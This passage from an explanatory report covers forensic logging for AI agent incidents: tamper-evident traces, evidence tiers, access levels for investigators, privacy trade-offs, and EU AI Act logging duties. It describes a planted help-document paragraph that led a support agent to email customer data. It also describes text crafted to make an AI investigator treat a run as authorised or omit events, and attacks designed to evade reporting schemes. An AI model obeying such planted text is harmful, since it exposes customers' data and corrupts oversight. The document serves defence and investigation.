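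Each recorder also numbers its entries separately for each channel. If memory write 43 follows memory write 41, the investigator knows that 42 is missing. Unlike a hash chain alone, this numbering gives some evidence of completeness. It covers only events that reached a recorder and received a number, so an action through an unmonitored channel leaves no gap. HANSARD therefore requires the company to list its monitored and known unmonitored channels in a signed profile before the system starts. An investigator can then distinguish missing evidence from evidence the company never planned to collect.

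The second adversary has a strategy that Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering. Suppose three agents can each send the customer records, and if one doesn't, another will. As with redundant documents, removing any one of them in a replay changes nothing. To detect this, HANSARD compares removing agents one at a time with removing them all:

ρ = (v(all agents) − Σ v(each agent alone)) / v(all agents),

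where v is the fall in the probability of harm when the replay leaves those agents out. With three interchangeable agents, removing all of them prevents the harm but removing one doesn't, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the three instead work in sequence and each step is essential, removing any one prevents the harm, and ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A value near 1 suggests that the combination of agents produced the harm.

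A high value is not evidence of bad intent. Companies often run interchangeable agents so that work continues if one fails, and these would also score near 1. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge this and haven't calibrated the measure.

HANSARD limits what an investigator may conclude according to the evidence available.

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story pieced together from the trace | A hypothesis |
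| E1 | A sealed record with checks for changes and gaps | What the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays with stated uncertainty | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent recorders in separate organisations | Which person or organisation was responsible |

In run 58c1, an ordinary trace would reach only E0, even if accurate. A sealed trace and repeated replays could establish that paragraph nine caused the email. But if the support company runs the help site, the agent and the mail gateway, all the recorders belong to one organisation, and HANSARD wouldn't allow a finding against the person behind guest-3051. This rule seems too strict for deciding whether to suspend an account, but sensible for a court case, where the company might have reason to blame an outsider.

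The tiers also depend on the model provider. If the provider changes the model without notice, the analyst may be unable to rerun the original step, in which case Sardianos and colleagues would withhold E2.

Sardianos and colleagues call their proposal an architecture, not a system, and report no tests of it. They leave open whether a company could practically record at all five points under a normal workload.

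### Misleading reasons and text aimed at the investigator

A complete and unaltered trace can still contain false statements, because it includes the model's own account of its reasons. That account is only a declared link, and signing the log doesn't make the account more reliable.

The proposals disagree about whether to keep the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns and may be covered by provider contracts that forbid customers to log it. Pustozerova and colleagues want it saved because it can help identify attacks. HANSARD includes it in the record but never infers a causal link from it. HANSARD's approach seems best because it keeps the reasoning available without assuming it is accurate.

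When the investigator is itself an AI model, the trace is also a source of untrusted text. The planted paragraph that misled the support agent will be in the investigator's context too, and an attacker who expects an automated review could add text meant to persuade the model that the run was authorised or to make it leave an event out of its summary. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could exploit an agent that writes or analyses incident reports, either to disclose information or to insert it. They also expect some attackers to study a reporting scheme and design attacks that it won't show.

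These are concerns raised by experts, and neither paper measures how often such attempts succeed. In HANSARD, the component that stores the evidence never accepts instructions from the text it has recorded. Ordinary software can follow that rule, but a language model might not, so it is safer to limit what the investigating model can do. It shouldn't be able to alter the record or send anything out, and each finding should cite record numbers that a person or a simple program can check. A person should also read a sample of the runs that the model cleared.

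### What different investigators can conclude

A regulator investigating run 58c1 would have much less evidence than the support company. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) organises investigations by what the investigator can access.

| Access | Typical investigator | Evidence | Conclusions it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's developer | Weights, training data and training records, with deployment records where available | Whether training data or a hidden backdoor contributed; the strongest causal claims |
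| Grey-box | A company that uses another developer's model | Prompts, logs, retrieved documents, tool calls and settings | How text or data may have led to an action; a partial account of the cause |
| Black-box | A regulator or outside response team | Inputs, outputs, timing and the reported model version | That the system behaves harmfully, usually without establishing why |

In an invented incident, a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and later makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspicious document in its store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its policy checks ran as configured. It has medium confidence in its account of how the behaviour passed through its systems. The regulator can show a harmful pattern, but its confidence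 is low because it can't tell whether the cause lies in the model or in its inputs, and the developer has already updated the model.

Hugging Face was close to the regulator's position in July, when it could describe the intruder's actions but not identify the model.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose these confidence levels to illustrate the scheme, which nobody has yet tested on a set of real investigations. Access to the weights also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Methods for linking a model's behaviour to particular training examples are often approximate in large models, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators rather than proof.

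The best level of access depends on the cause. For planted text, the grey-box records matter most, because the weights of the support agent's model would not show who wrote paragraph nine of H-112. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real access does not fit neatly into the three levels. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

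They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The processor's working memory disappears first, followed by the assembled context and network traffic in transit. Logs, document stores and agent memory last longer, and weights and training data last longest. An investigator should collect the short-lived evidence first. Much of that evidence survives only if the company had already set its software to record it, while the most durable evidence usually belongs to the developer. The company that first notices the harm may therefore be unable to obtain either kind.

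An outside investigator also needs to know that the model under test is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an action and the exact model, settings and retrieved material behind it. They describe this capability as missing, and until providers offer it, an analyst who replays R5 through a provider's interface has to trust the version name the interface returns.

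### Privacy against evidence

The trace of run 58c1 contains the details of twelve customers at least three times: in the result of R4, in the model's next input, and in the email. A coding agent's trace may contain working passwords. Someone who stole the trace store could therefore get more than the original attacker did.

| Measure | Benefit | Where it weakens an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting text before storage | A later breach can't expose text that was never stored | The filter may remove the clue, and a replay uses different text from the original |
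| Restricting access | The full evidence survives | Outsiders depend on the operator to choose what they see, and one stolen administrator account may expose everything |
| Deleting records early | Less data is at risk at any time | A slow attack may outlast the records |
| Sharing hashes and keeping the content encrypted | Outsiders can check that a record is unaltered without reading it | Nobody can search or replay a hash, and losing the content or its key leaves only proof that a record existed |

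Sharing hashes is the least familiar of these. In the Agent Flight Recorder, outsiders can see each event's hash, tool name and time, but each event's content is encrypted with its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys. After decrypting an event, the auditor hashes the text and compares the result with the hash the company committed to earlier.

This works only if the operator cooperates. The operator can refuse to release an event, although the visible list would still show what to ask for. The software also derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can read every event in the batch. The hashes can leak information too. Someone who suspects that a short record contains a particular phone number can hash that guess and compare the hashes, unless the software mixed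 in a secret random value before hashing the record.

Hashes also make it possible to delete content without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorisation service that runs outside the agent's machine, erases the encrypted content of old records but keeps their hashes and decisions, and adds the erasure to the chain as a new entry. Deleting whole records would be riskier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that a retention policy has to preserve enough of the chain to verify it.

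Erasing content this way may not satisfy data protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does, since the remaining tool names and times might still identify someone. Destroying one event's key also achieves little while the batch key exists, because the software can use the batch key to derive the event's key again.

HANSARD keeps hashes for years and content for a shorter time. That seems a reasonable compromise for the support desk, provided the company keeps the full content long enough to notice an attack.

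### EU logging duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for at least six months. This requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it in July, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Provision | Who it applies to | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | High-risk AI systems | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
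| Article 19 | Companies that provide high-risk systems | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 26(6) | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |

The earlier date is for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and some biometric identification. The later one is for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. If a system is on the market before its date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

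An agent that answers tickets about invoice exports is probably not high-risk, so the support company would have no logging duty under these articles. They would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants.

The duties are also fairly general. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article lists minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. As Pustozerova and colleagues note, the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. It doesn't require hash chains or signatures either. More detailed standards are coming, but according to Zhao, the main international and European drafts on logging were still awaiting approval in September.

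Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page and the copy of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site. If one company runs the agent and another supplies the model, each has to keep only the logs it controls. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different one.

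The duty to report serious incidents has a different timetable. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Article 73 has applied to providers of high-risk systems since 2 August 2026. The duty applies only when harm has occurred, so a provider wouldn't have to report a hijacked agent that caused none. The July regulation also postponed most of the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is unclear who has to report before December 2027.

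The regulation lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to retain data that the office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers systems that the office supervises directly, including many that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Such an order could stop the routine deletion of traces once an investigation has begun, but it can't restore those already deleted.
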